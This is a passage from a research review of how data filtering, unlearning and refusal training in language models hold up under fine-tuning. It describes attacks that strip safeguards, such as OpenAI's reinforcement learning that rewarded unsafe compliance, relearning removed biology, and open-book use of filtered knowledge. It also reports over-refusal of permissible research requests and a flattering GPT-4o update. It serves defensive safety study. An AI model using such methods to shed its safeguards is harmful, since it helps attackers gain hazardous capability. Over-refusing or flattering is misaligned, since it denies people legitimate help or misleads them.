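The initial rise in loss is a poor guide to how hard the removed knowledge is to relearn. RMU raised the largest model's PubMed loss by 4.05 above the unfiltered level, while filtering alone raised it by 0.21, yet adding RMU meant that relearning took only about 50% more training. The researchers found something similar when they changed the optimiser. Their method keeps separate running averages of past gradients for ordinary training and for gradient ascent. When the two shared their averages in the smallest model, the initial rise in PubMed loss grew from 0.47 to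 10.99, but relearning took no more training. Sharing also did much more damage to the model's knowledge of biology, which it was supposed to keep.

### Editing the embeddings of a finished model

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, try to erase knowledge durably without any pretraining. They target the embedding, the list of numbers that a model looks up for each token before any other processing. Most unlearning methods change later parts of the network, but if the embedding of "Hogwarts" still carries information about Harry Potter, it may help the model relearn the rest.

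Their method, EMBER, breaks the embeddings into shared components and looks for components that belong to the concept. It then subtracts these from the embedding e_t of each affected token t:

$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in C} Y_{i,t}\, z_i$$

Here C is the set of components linked to the concept, z_i is one component, Y_{i,t} is the amount of that component in the token, and δ is the strength of the edit. The method changes at most 0.14% of the vocabulary for each concept.

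Suslik and colleagues erased 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, baseball and uranium, from two chat models, then fine-tuned the models on paragraphs that discussed each concept but left out the answers to the test questions. They combined EMBER with RMU, with CRISP (which trains a model to suppress internal features linked to a concept), and with SNMF (which removes such features from the weights of later layers). The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 84.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly before erasure.

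| Method | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 52% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1% | 35% |

EMBER made a large difference, and when it was combined with SNMF, the model recovered only about six points. The combination also lowered accuracy on similar topics from 92.4% to 76.4% and MMLU from 65.0% to 60.4%.

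There are reasons to doubt that the edits erase knowledge. Suslik and colleagues did not compare the edited models with one that had never learned the concepts. They also used one learning rate and two passes through the data for every model. A wider search of training settings might recover more, as it did for Deeb and Roger with RepNoise.

The strength of the edits is another reason to doubt that the method removes knowledge. Setting δ to 1 removes exactly the part of the embedding that the method links to the concept, but on Llama the erasure kept improving until δ was between 50 and 100. An edit that strong pushes the embedding far in the opposite direction, which looks more like disrupting how the model processes a word than removing stored knowledge about the concept.

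Suslik and colleagues expect the concept to remain available through words in other languages, because they edited only English tokens. Gemma 2, their other model, uses the same matrix to read and produce tokens, and they edited only the copy used for reading. They point out that an attacker with the weights could undo the edit by copying the original back.

### Why relearning costs can't be ranked across studies

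Undoing document filtering took 85 to 92 million tokens in the Wikipedia experiment and 0.10 million in the largest *DETER* model. The first figure is almost a thousand times the second, but the two studies differ in many ways.

| | Wikipedia biology | *DETER* medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 254 million weights | 1.03 billion weights |
| Pretraining text | Wikipedia | Educational web pages |
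| Fine-tuning text | Wikipedia, half of it biology | PubMed papers |
| Target to reach | Unfiltered model's loss on Wikipedia biology | Unfiltered model's loss on PubMed papers |
| Subject tokens per step | 260,000 | 41,000 |
| Model that received RMU | Unfiltered | Filtered |

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so any explanation is an inference. Model size is a very unlikely explanation, because the *DETER* model with 224 million weights, slightly smaller than the Wikipedia model, needed only 0.12 million tokens. A less thorough filter is also unlikely, because the medical filter caught 99% of the medical documents in a test sample, while the weak Wikipedia filter left all the articles on medicine in place.

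The most likely cause is how the target was set. In the Wikipedia experiment, the unfiltered model had trained on thousands of articles just like the ones used to set the target, and a filtered model had to match it. In the medical experiment, the unfiltered model had trained on web pages, so it had no special advantage in predicting research papers. The filtered model started only 0.21 behind and closed the gap in two or three steps.

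That was probably too little training to teach the filtered model much medicine. *DETER* also measured how much probability the models gave to the correct answers to medical questions. At 521 million weights, the filtered model's loss on those answers was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning, and the difference was 1.54 when it reached the PubMed target. It had caught up at predicting papers but had not improved on the questions. Training on papers may have made it slightly worse at answering questions in general, but the result supports the suspicion that 100,000 tokens mainly teach a model how medical papers are written.

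The attacks also differed. The *DETER* researchers searched for the learning rate that defeated each model fastest. Shilov and colleagues describe no such search, so a better-tuned attack might have restored their model's knowledge of biology with less text. Step size also matters, because a single step in the Wikipedia experiment used more than twice as many tokens on the subject as the entire attack on the largest filtered medical model.

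Dividing the training needed to undo each method by the training needed to undo RMU doesn't solve the problem. The medical study applied RMU to a model that was already filtered, so its figure of 0.15 million tokens is for defeating both safeguards. The other studies applied RMU to an unfiltered model, but their ratios still differ. Undoing filtering took about seven times as much training as undoing RMU in the Wikipedia experiment, but only 1.5 times as much in Rathi and Radford's largest models.

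The figures of 92 million tokens for selective gradient masking and 2.09 million for gradient ascent therefore don't show that masking is 44 times as durable. *DETER* leaves that comparison to future work. The results of the embedding experiments can't be expressed as token counts, because Suslik and colleagues measured accuracy after a fixed amount of training.

### Is actively suppressed knowledge missing?

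Active suppression makes the distinction between missing and suppressed knowledge less clear, though more so for some of the four methods than for others. A distilled student's weights never held the knowledge, except for whatever the teacher revealed. Selective gradient masking lets the model learn the subject and then deletes the weights that hold most of it, so most of the knowledge is missing and a small remainder may be suppressed. Editing the embeddings probably leaves most of the knowledge in place, but the model can no longer properly process the words used to reach it.

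Gradient ascent during pretraining is the hardest method to classify. The filter keeps most medical text out of ordinary training, but the suppression steps train the model to assign some of that text a lower probability. These steps could leave the model with an unusually low probability for the correct answer, the trace that Kaleem found in models unlearned after training. By Deeb and Roger's definition, such a trace would mean the information was still present, but nobody has looked for one in models trained this way.

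The largest *DETER* model's PubMed loss was 8.04 above the unfiltered level, compared with 0.21 for filtering alone. The filtered model had missed the same pages, so a lack of medical knowledge can't explain the difference. Harmless fine-tuning might therefore remove much of the extra loss without teaching the model any medicine. All the relearning tests of these four methods used text on the removed subject, so they don't show whether fine-tuning on something unrelated, such as arithmetic, would do this. If it did, the model should end up with about as little medical knowledge as one trained with filtering alone, unless it had learned some medicine from the suppression steps.

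## Why does fine-tuning restore a behaviour but not missing knowledge?

Fine-tuning a model on arithmetic can make it give an answer that its weights already encode, but can't supply one that they never encoded. Information theory provides a proof of this for one kind of fact. The proof doesn't explain why refusals decline so quickly, or why some safe behaviours survive the same training.

### The information argument

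Take a question whose answer nobody can guess, and call the answer Y. Let θ be the weights before fine-tuning, D the fine-tuning data, and R the randomness in the training run, such as the order of the examples. Fine-tuning is a calculation that turns θ, D and R into new weights θ′. The argument needs two assumptions:

- The weights hold no information about the answer, so I(θ;Y) = 0. Deeb and Roger use this condition to define complete removal.
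- D and R are jointly independent of θ and Y, so they don't help anyone work out the answer, even someone who also has the weights.

The total information about the answer in all three ingredients is then

$$I(\theta, D, R;\,Y) = I(\theta;Y) + I(D,R;\,Y \mid \theta) = 0 + 0$$

The data-processing inequality states that a calculation can't produce more information about Y than its inputs contain. Since θ′ comes entirely from θ, D and R,

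$$I(\theta';Y) \le I(\theta, D, R;\,Y) = 0$$

This holds for any learning rate, any number of epochs, and both LoRA and full fine-tuning, as long as nobody uses the correct answers to choose between these settings.

The weights and the fine-tuning data can jointly determine a fact that neither determines alone. Suppose the shell of the turnip virus is equally likely to have 60 or 180 protein copies, and a model has learned only that a second virus has the same number. The weights alone leave both numbers equally likely. Fine-tuning data that give the second virus's number don't mention the turnip virus, but combined with the weights they determine its number too. An encyclopedia might supply a missing fact like this, but arithmetic problems are very unlikely to.

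### Two thousand bits

Suppose a test has 1,000 four-choice questions, and somebody picked the correct option for each one independently and at random. Each answer carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the whole test carries 2,000 bits. A model that has never seen the answers has none of these bits, and a set of arithmetic problems supplies none. Its choice ŷ on each question is therefore independent of the correct answer, and

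$$P(\hat{y}=Y) = \sum_{y=1}^{4} P(\hat{y}=y)\,P(Y=y) = \tfrac14$$

The model should get 250 questions right on average, both before and after fine-tuning. Luck alone would usually put the score between 223 and 277. A researcher who fine-tuned ten such models and reported only the best would see a score of about 27%, because they would be using the test answers to choose the model.

A refusing model that has learned the answers already has all 2,000 bits. Fine-tuning needs to change only what the model does with them, whether the refusal is a wrapper around the answer or a separate route to the output. That change can take few bits to describe. For example, a rule for whether to comply or refuse in each of the 11 categories that Qi and colleagues tested takes at most 11 bits. The arithmetic data are also relevant to this rule because every question in them gets an answer.

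The guarantee is exact only when the weights hold no information at all. To answer such questions with accuracy p, a model needs at least this many bits per question:

$$2 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2 (1-p) - (1-p)\log_2 3$$

At 50% accuracy this comes to about 0.21 bits per question, or 208 bits for the whole 1,000-question test, which is about a tenth of the total. At 30% accuracy it is about 9 bits for the whole test. A filter that misses a little text could therefore leave a model scoring clearly above chance.

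Real tests also have patterns that the imaginary one lacks. On WMDP-Bio, for example, the longest answer is often correct, and harmless data could teach a model to pick the longest answer without teaching it any biology.

### Facts, skills and inferences

The argument is much weaker for skills, because mutual information measures what an ideal reader could work out from the weights, which can be more than the model itself can compute. The rules of arithmetic fully determine the product of two six-digit numbers, but a model that can't multiply will still get it wrong. Training on other multiplication problems can teach it a method that works on this one.

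A harmful task may need both specific facts and general skills. An exact quantity in a laboratory protocol may be impossible to deduce, but harmless scientific or coding data could improve a model's ability to plan the work and find errors. WMDP includes questions on both facts and skills, and Deeb and Roger removed the skill-based ones when they filtered it for overlap.

Some facts, such as the turnip virus's 180 protein copies, also follow partly from what a filtered model still knows. Fine-tuning on arithmetic can't add to that knowledge, but it might make the model better at inferring those facts, so its accuracy could rise.

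The second assumption doesn't hold when the model is fine-tuned on the removed subject, because the data then contain the answers. Experiments are needed to show how quickly the model learns them.

Fine-tuning can restore an answer that the weights still hold, but it may not. Shang and colleagues found a case where it mostly didn't. They trained Zephyr 7B, which had learned biology in pretraining, to copy the predictions of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model on WMDP's biology material. Fine-tuning the resulting model on arithmetic raised its accuracy on the answer-by-answer version of WMDP-Bio only from 31.32% to 31.97%. The RMU version of Zephyr gained about eight points from the same fine-tuning.

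The copying may have erased the biology knowledge or hidden it somewhere that arithmetic doesn't affect, as copying hid Korean in the bilingual model that Lee, Foote and colleagues trained. Deeb and Roger's retraining test would help settle which happened. The copying also lowered the model's MMLU score, to 52.8% compared with 57.4% for the RMU version.

### Why tendencies spread

We can't predict from this argument how quickly fine-tuning will remove a model's refusals. Two models that store the same answers and refuse equally often can lose their refusals at very different rates when fine-tuned on the same data.

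*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) suggests that the loss of refusals depends on whether harmless data train a model to override them. In its experiments, fine-tuning on ordinary harmless instructions preserved refusals. The researchers then added safety-sensitive keywords to such instructions, which made the original model more likely to refuse, but kept the harmless answers as the training targets. A model fine-tuned on these examples also complied with harmful requests. It had apparently learned a general habit of answering where it would once have refused.

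Good behaviour can spread in the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement-learning data with health conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The model did better on 17 of 19 tests outside health than a model with the same amount of ordinary training. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

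A tendency learned in one subject can therefore change how a model behaves in another. Knowledge of independent facts doesn't transfer this way, because learning one fact doesn't help the model infer another. This helps explain how fine-tuning on arithmetic could change a model's answers about malware without teaching it virology.

### Is behaviour fragile as such?

Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning changes behaviour more easily than knowledge, whatever the weights contain. This would explain why fine-tuning removes refusals and why the effects of filtering last. It would also explain why unlearning fails, if suppressing a fact counts as a behaviour. But it predicts that safe behaviour will be fragile even when a model learns it in pretraining, and several studies have now tested this.

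In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues built the SafeLM model mentioned earlier. They pretrained several 1.7-billion-weight models on different text, gave them the same later safety training, and then fine-tuned them on GSM8K. The table shows the attack success rate after fine-tuning. Each of the last three rows adds to the one above.

| Pretraining text | Attack success after GSM8K |
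|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus unsafe text rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Removing unsafe text made the model's refusals slightly less durable, while adding examples of how to handle such text made them more durable. This is nearly the reverse of the biology result, where removing text was enough.

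#### Filtering for toxicity

O'Brien and colleagues took one of these filtered models and a model trained on raw text, and fine-tuned both for five epochs on 3,900 harmful requests with harmful answers. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant on average, and it was much easier to break by putting examples of harmful compliance in the prompt. This test doesn't show what fine-tuning on harmless data would do, but the experiment by Maini and colleagues does.

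O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for what they call propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply. A model doesn't need any particular knowledge to behave in these ways.

One reason for this distinction is how much information the model lacks. A model that can write English and follow instructions already has nearly everything it needs to attempt a harmful answer. A few examples in a prompt can supply the rest, but not thousands of unrelated facts about viruses. A model trained on data with toxic text filtered out also still has to either comply or refuse, and without relevant examples it follows its general tendency to be helpful.

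Tendencies other than refusal show the same pattern. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked 6.9-billion-weight models to choose between a safe and an unsafe action in scenarios about AI systems. A model pretrained on ordinary text chose the unsafe action 45% of the time. Filtering out discussion of AI reduced this to 31%, and adding synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well reduced it to 9%. The added documents made up about 1% of the training text. On questions with no matching documents, the rate still fell from 40% to 6%.

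Tice and colleagues also report that these tendencies persisted through further training on harmless data. Choosing between two written options is a much easier test than a real conversation, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that all behaviour is fragile.

#### Separating safety from weakness

SafeLM's poor general ability might explain some of its safety. Shang and colleagues provide a way to check. They trained SmolLM2, the more capable model with the same architecture, to match SafeLM's predictions, while also training it on ordinary instructions. In one version, SmolLM2 generated the replies and learned to match SafeLM's predictions at each token. In another, SmolLM2 trained on replies that SafeLM had generated.

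| Model | Attack success, before and after GSM8K | Average of four ability tests |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLM | 0.16% → 0.80% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2 with ordinary safety training | 2.58% → 14.16% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM2 copying SafeLM on SmolLM2's replies | 0.16% → 5.16% | 48.2% |
| SmolLM2 copying SafeLM on SafeLM's replies | 0.31% → 15.47% | 46.5% |
| SmolLM2 copying a model with ordinary safety training, on SmolLM2's replies | 1.78% → 15.82% | 48.1% |

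The version that copied SafeLM on its own replies was as capable as the model with ordinary safety training, but its attack success rate rose by less than half as much, so lower capability can't explain that difference. Lower capability could still explain part of the gap between this version and SafeLM.

The method helped larger models less. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, attack success was 11.57% for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 18.74% with ordinary safety training, and 11.86% for Llama 3 8B, compared with 16.66%. The method worked well for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which also handles images. Fine-tuning it on science questions raised attack success from 0% to 8.82%, compared with 33.26% after ordinary safety training.

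Safe behaviour can still be lost. When Shang and colleagues replaced 20% of the arithmetic examples with harmful ones, the SmolLM2 model that had copied SafeLM lost its advantage. SafeLM did better, but it still gave harmful answers to 23.2% of harmful questions, and to 40.8% when 40% of the examples were harmful.

The size of the effect also depends on the experiment. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, attacks on SafeLM succeeded less than 1% of the time here, compared with 20% for the closest model in the experiments by Maini and colleagues. The ordinary models also had a lower rate here, about 14% compared with 39%. Different training settings or ways of sampling replies probably explain much of this, so the ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the percentages.

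### Timing, depth or information?

SafeLM's refusals may be durable because the model learned them early, because it saw a great deal of relevant text, or because that text covered more situations. Comparing SafeLM with ordinary safety training can't separate these explanations, because all three factors change at once. For example, Maini and colleagues tested a tag that marks unsafe text. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time when the tag appeared in pretraining and about 30% when it appeared only in later instruction training, but the model that saw the tag in pretraining had also seen far more tagged text.

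#### Starting earlier or later

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1.7-billion-weight models on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the rewritten text and refusals at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until then, the models saw only safe text. With ordinary sampling, the model that got them after 20% was the safest after fine-tuning on GSM8K. Introducing them at the start was best when the researchers also used the tag to discard risky replies as the model wrote them.

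A later start also meant less safety text. Sam and colleagues point out that more text didn't consistently make models safer, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. But the experiment can't separate the effects of timing and quantity, because no two models saw the same amount of safety text at different times.

Other results suggest that an early start isn't necessary. Tice and colleagues added their documents to one model only in a final stage of one billion tokens, using about a tenth as much synthetic text. After the same post-training, it chose the unsafe action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen such documents throughout. SmolLM2 gained some of SafeLM's durability even though it copied SafeLM only after finishing pretraining.

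Reinforcement learning comes later still. When Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned their models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, the model trained on beneficial traits in several subjects kept more of its good behaviour than the baseline, although both had used the same amount of computation. They have not isolated the cause. In a similar test by Tice and colleagues, the added pretraining documents gave no consistent protection. The two studies used different models and measures, but the effects of late training can evidently last through further fine-tuning, while those of early training sometimes do not.

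#### The spring theory

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a theory based on the amount of data. They treat a model as a way of compressing its training text, and compare each dataset to a spring whose stiffness is the dataset's size. If further training disturbs the model, the change Δ in its fit to each dataset should roughly satisfy

$$|D_{\text{pretraining}}|\;\Delta_{\text{pretraining}} \approx |D_{\text{refusals}}|\;\Delta_{\text{refusals}}$$

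If a model was trained on a thousand times as much pretraining text as refusal data, further fine-tuning would worsen its fit to the refusals about a thousand times as much as its fit to the pretraining text. In experiments, aligned behaviour declined quickly at first, then more slowly once the model was close to its pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and those with more pretraining data.

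The theory explains SafeLM, because SafeLM learned to refuse from the large dataset as well as the small one. It also fits the filtered models, which learned no dangerous knowledge in pretraining that they could return to. But the theorem assumes that the model trains on all the datasets together. Real fine-tuning uses only the new data, and nothing in its loss protects the old datasets in proportion to their size. The theorem also has no term for the order of training, so it can't show whether timing matters.

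Ji and colleagues also claim that more deeply aligned models return to their pretrained behaviour faster, which they call rebound. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes this to a stronger restoring force on a model that has moved further from its pretrained state. The evidence comes from fine-tuning on data that oppose the alignment, so it may not apply to arithmetic. If it does, adding more refusal examples after pretraining could be a poor defence.

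Quantity alone doesn't explain the copying experiments either. SmolLM2 kept its refusals better when it learned to copy SafeLM on its own replies than when it did so on SafeLM's replies. In the second case, it lost them about as easily as a model with ordinary safety training. Training on SmolLM2's own replies let SafeLM correct it partway through a harmful answer, which ordinary refusal training rarely does. This fits the evidence that shallow refusals depend on their opening words.

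Information content best explains why filtered knowledge stays out. Arithmetic data doesn't contain that knowledge, so no amount of training on it should bring the knowledge back. Information content can't explain why SafeLM keeps its refusals and SmolLM2 loses them, since both models can produce harmful text. Depth of training explains that difference better, if depth means how many situations the training covers as well as how much text it uses. Timing has the weakest support as a separate cause.

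### An experiment to separate them

A suitable experiment would use small models and invented facts, so that researchers know exactly what each model has learned. They would pretrain some models on text containing 1,000 random four-choice facts and others on the same text without them. They would also teach every model to refuse questions about those facts, either early or late in pretraining, using either a small or a large amount of refusal text. That gives eight kinds of model, each needing several runs.

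The learning rate usually falls during pretraining, so the researchers would have to keep it the same for early and late refusal training. Models trained early to refuse might also lose some of that behaviour before pretraining ended, so all the models should refuse equally often before fine-tuning starts.

The researchers would then fine-tune every model on the same arithmetic problems and measure how often each one still refused. In a separate test, they would make each model choose an option for every question, so that refusals couldn't affect the measure of its knowledge. Models without the facts should still score near 25% on this test, whether or not they keep refusing. If the timing of refusal training matters most, refusals learned early should last longer, even in models trained on few examples. If the amount matters most, models trained on more refusal text should keep refusing,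 whether that text came early or late in training.

A second set of facts would test whether knowledge is inherently more durable than behaviour. The researchers would teach the model these facts late in training, using as many tokens as the smaller set of refusals. If fine-tuning on arithmetic weakened the refusals but not the new facts, behaviour would be more fragile than knowledge. If both faded at about the same rate, the fragility of refusals would have more to do with how little training they usually get.

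## Which risks does each safeguard leave open?

Data filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that somebody gives it. Refusal training leaves dangerous information in the weights, where later fine-tuning can expose it. Unlearning can reduce both risks, but usually not for long once somebody trains the model further. How much these risks matter depends on who controls the weights after release and whether a harmful request requires rare knowledge.

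### Looking up what the model never learned

If somebody gives the filtered model an encyclopedia entry on turnip yellow mosaic virus and asks how many protein copies make up the virus's shell, the model will probably answer 180. It can read the number from the entry even though it never learned it in training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions on the biology they had filtered out. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote the questions from the abstracts of 1,000 papers. An expert should be able to answer each question from memory, while a non-expert should find it hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The safeguarded models took the test closed-book and open-book.

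When the prompt included the abstract, which contained the answer, the filtered models and the unfiltered model all did well, but models treated with circuit breaking struggled. Circuit breaking disrupts the activations that biology text produces, including text in the prompt. The same disruption would presumably make these models bad at summarising a harmless virology paper.

A developer can use both safeguards on one model. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding circuit breaking to a filtered model blocked open-book answers. It also helped against attacks that put 16 solved questions in the prompt or altered the model's activations directly, but it improved resistance to fine-tuning only slightly, if at all. No defence they tried, including the combination, withstood fine-tuning followed by the open-book test.

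That attack was deliberate, but harmless training may open the same gap. Fine-tuning on WikiText undid circuit breaking in the unfiltered model. A company that fine-tunes a filtered and circuit-broken model on its own documents could therefore lose the circuit breaking and keep only the filtering. The model could then again use text it is given about the removed subject.

The open-book test is the easiest case for the user because the passage always contains the answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the right passage can also read it without the model. A harder task might require finding and combining many papers, and a model that doesn't know the subject might search badly. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note that human experts search their own field better than non-experts do, but they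 know of no direct test of whether the same is true of large models.

### What filtering can't cover, and what it costs

A model can help with many harmful requests without rare knowledge. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 15 categories of harm that the company tests for. Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons clearly depend on specialist knowledge. For fraud, harassment, hate speech and most of the others, a model can learn nearly everything it needs from ordinary text, so removing virology papers doesn't reduce those risks. Computer security knowledge is even harder to filter, because what attackers need to know overlaps with what defenders need to know.

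Filtering can also fail in models trained on DNA and protein sequences, such as Evo 2. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes research on such models after developers had removed data on dangerous pathogens. The research found that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it. One possible reason is that sequences from related organisms carry much of the same information, as the relatives of the turnip virus do.

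The filter mostly hinders people with good reasons to ask. Most use of AI in biology is legitimate, as SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* points out, and only a small part of the knowledge needs protection. A vaccine researcher who needs that part can't get it from the filtered model, and no account setting can restore it.

The open-book result suggests a partial remedy. O'Brien and colleagues propose that a provider could connect its filtered model to a database of the missing knowledge for trusted users only. This works only while the provider runs the model, because anyone can supply the documents to a model with open weights.

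#### The price of putting knowledge back

An attacker can also train the knowledge back in. Computing power is hardly an obstacle, but O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be the bottleneck. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. But a dataset has to be built only once, since anyone who has it can share it.

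*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes that filtering slows an attacker at all. It argues that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured is an artefact of how they parameterised the model, and reports reproducing that resistance in the unfiltered model, with little compute, by changing the parameterisation.

A one-weight example shows how this is possible. Suppose a network stores v and computes with w = cv. Its predictions depend only on w, but a gradient step on v changes w by

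$$\Delta w = c\,\Delta v = -\,c^2\,\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

When c is 0.1, the network learns 100 times more slowly at the same learning rate η, although its knowledge is unchanged. An attacker could cancel the slowdown by raising the learning rate, but that is harder if each weight has a different c.

Slow relearning is weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge, because rescaling an unfiltered model's weights can also make it learn slowly. This objection doesn't affect the WikiText result. An unfiltered model with rescaled weights would still answer the biology questions before any fine-tuning, while the filtered models couldn't answer them even after fine-tuning on WikiText. The objection would matter most to developers if rescaling could also speed up learning, because an attacker could then teach a filtered model faster.

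### What refusals offer in return

Refusal training takes comparatively little compute, because it starts from a finished model and needs little data. Reflection AI pretrained Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion weights, on 23.8 trillion tokens. It then trained one copy for safety and another for general ability, and merged the two by distillation. Safety examples made up only 1.6% of the data in the safety copy's first round of post-training. If the refusals are too strict or too lax, a developer can change the examples and retrain without repeating the pretraining.

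Refusals can also depend on who is asking. A provider can let the model answer a vetted virologist's questions and refuse the same questions from the public, because the knowledge is still in the model.

Current models are imperfect at separating high-risk requests from harmless ones. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) introduces a test of biology refusals because some models freely give out high-risk information while others refuse harmless science. Reflection AI ran the test on 13 open-weight models. One of them, Beam, refused 64.6% of the 398 high-risk requests, the second-highest rate, and answered 97.2% of the 144 harmless ones. Ten of the models refused 35.9% or less of the high-risk requests before anyone had fine-tuned them.

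Models can also refuse too much. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* criticizes "refusal-first" behaviour for disrupting legitimate research. In Reflection AI's tests, Beam failed to help with about 29% of requests that were sensitive but permissible. It refused only 2.3% of 100,000 everyday prompts, so the problem mainly affects people whose work is close to what the model is meant to refuse. Excessive refusals are easier to correct than a filter that removes too much.

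### Keeping a safeguard in repair

A provider that hosts a customer's fine-tuned model can maintain its refusals. Before training, it can screen the customer's data with a method such as DataShield. During training, it can mix in safety examples. This adds the term for preserving old behaviour that the ordinary fine-tuning loss lacks:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid u_i;\,\theta+\Delta\theta)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{n} -\log p(r_j \mid x_j;\,\theta+\Delta\theta)$$

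The first sum covers the customer's m examples. The second covers n safety prompts x, each paired with the reply r that the provider wants, and λ sets the weight of this second sum. If every r were a refusal, the model could lower the second sum by refusing anything that sounds sensitive. The safety set therefore also needs harmless requests that look harmful, paired with helpful answers. Reflection AI included such requests in its safety data for the same reason.

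After training, the provider can test the model again and repair it if necessary. In experiments by Guo, Chen and colleagues, ten safety examples were enough to restore lost refusals after a short run. A provider that used K-FADE can instead add the saved weight change back. After either repair, the provider needs to test the model again, on harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

Beam's development shows why a single test at the end of safety training isn't enough. Reinforcement learning raised the safety copy's refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms and lowered its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. The merger then lowered those refusals by 4.4% and raised compliance by 9.9%. The balance between the two shifted at each stage even though Reflection AI was trying to preserve safety throughout. A customer who trains only for accuracy on invoices has even less reason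 to expect refusals to stay the same.

Customers can still disguise harmful training data when a provider hosts the model, and Casper and colleagues list reliable detection as an open problem. But the provider can withdraw the model if it discovers a problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, then went back to an earlier version.

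OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model in August 2025, and people were soon downloading it more than three million times a month. OpenAI can't replace those copies. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, along with safety examples and instructions for testing, but it can't make anyone use them, and people who want the refusals gone will keep the old copy. A careful company can maintain its own fine-tuned copy, but it has to know that fine-tuning on harmless data may have weakened the refusals.

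Filtering needs the least upkeep after harmless fine-tuning because there is nothing to restore, but its mistakes are harder to fix. If a developer finds after release that the filter missed an important group of documents, it must retrain the model or use unlearning, and neither changes the copies people already have.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but not the means to build such a model from scratch.

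They first removed the refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe prompts. Refusal rates fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They then trained it to do as well as possible on biology, with specialist data and a web browser. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered model beat the estimated expert score of about 20%, but it still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

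Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to the loss of refusals and to browsing. Their finding is stronger evidence than the open-book test was that looking things up helps with difficult tasks. It also shows that gpt-oss already had much of the ability but refused to use it.

The altered gpt-oss model scored slightly above OpenAI's o3 on one of four biology tests and below it on the other three. OpenAI had judged that o3 fell below its "High" threshold, the point at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety advisory group reached the same conclusion about the altered model. OpenAI released gpt-oss because it seemed insufficiently capable even without its refusals. This justification becomes weaker as models become more capable.

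We can learn little about filtering from the study. OpenAI had filtered the pretraining data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount taken from several biology datasets, but gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. The two models may differ in other ways, but half of a large body of text still gives a model a lot to learn from. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, removed nearly every document that their word list flagged.

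Wallace and colleagues also didn't try to teach the model the removed documents, and they list this as a limitation. They compared gpt-oss with other open models but fine-tuned only gpt-oss, so the others might have done better with the same fine-tuning.

### What other developers disclose

Few developers have published anything similar. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models released between January and October 2025. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, in anything from a sentence to a full section, and some of those passages concerned post-training data. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering, and only OpenAI reported testing what fine-tuning could do. Developers may do more than they report, but outsiders can't check a filter if the report says only that it exists. O'Brien and colleagues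 found that the developers who mentioned filtering gave no precise account of what they removed, how much, or how well it worked.

Beam, released in November 2026, illustrates that filtering pretraining data does not guarantee that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. Reflection AI reports that it removed duplicates, sexual content, sensitive personal data and operational material on hacking from the pretraining text, but left filters for specific harms to future models. Beam scored 61% on a test of laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, the highest of the 13 models, though the top five were within a point of each other. The reference score for human experts is 31%.

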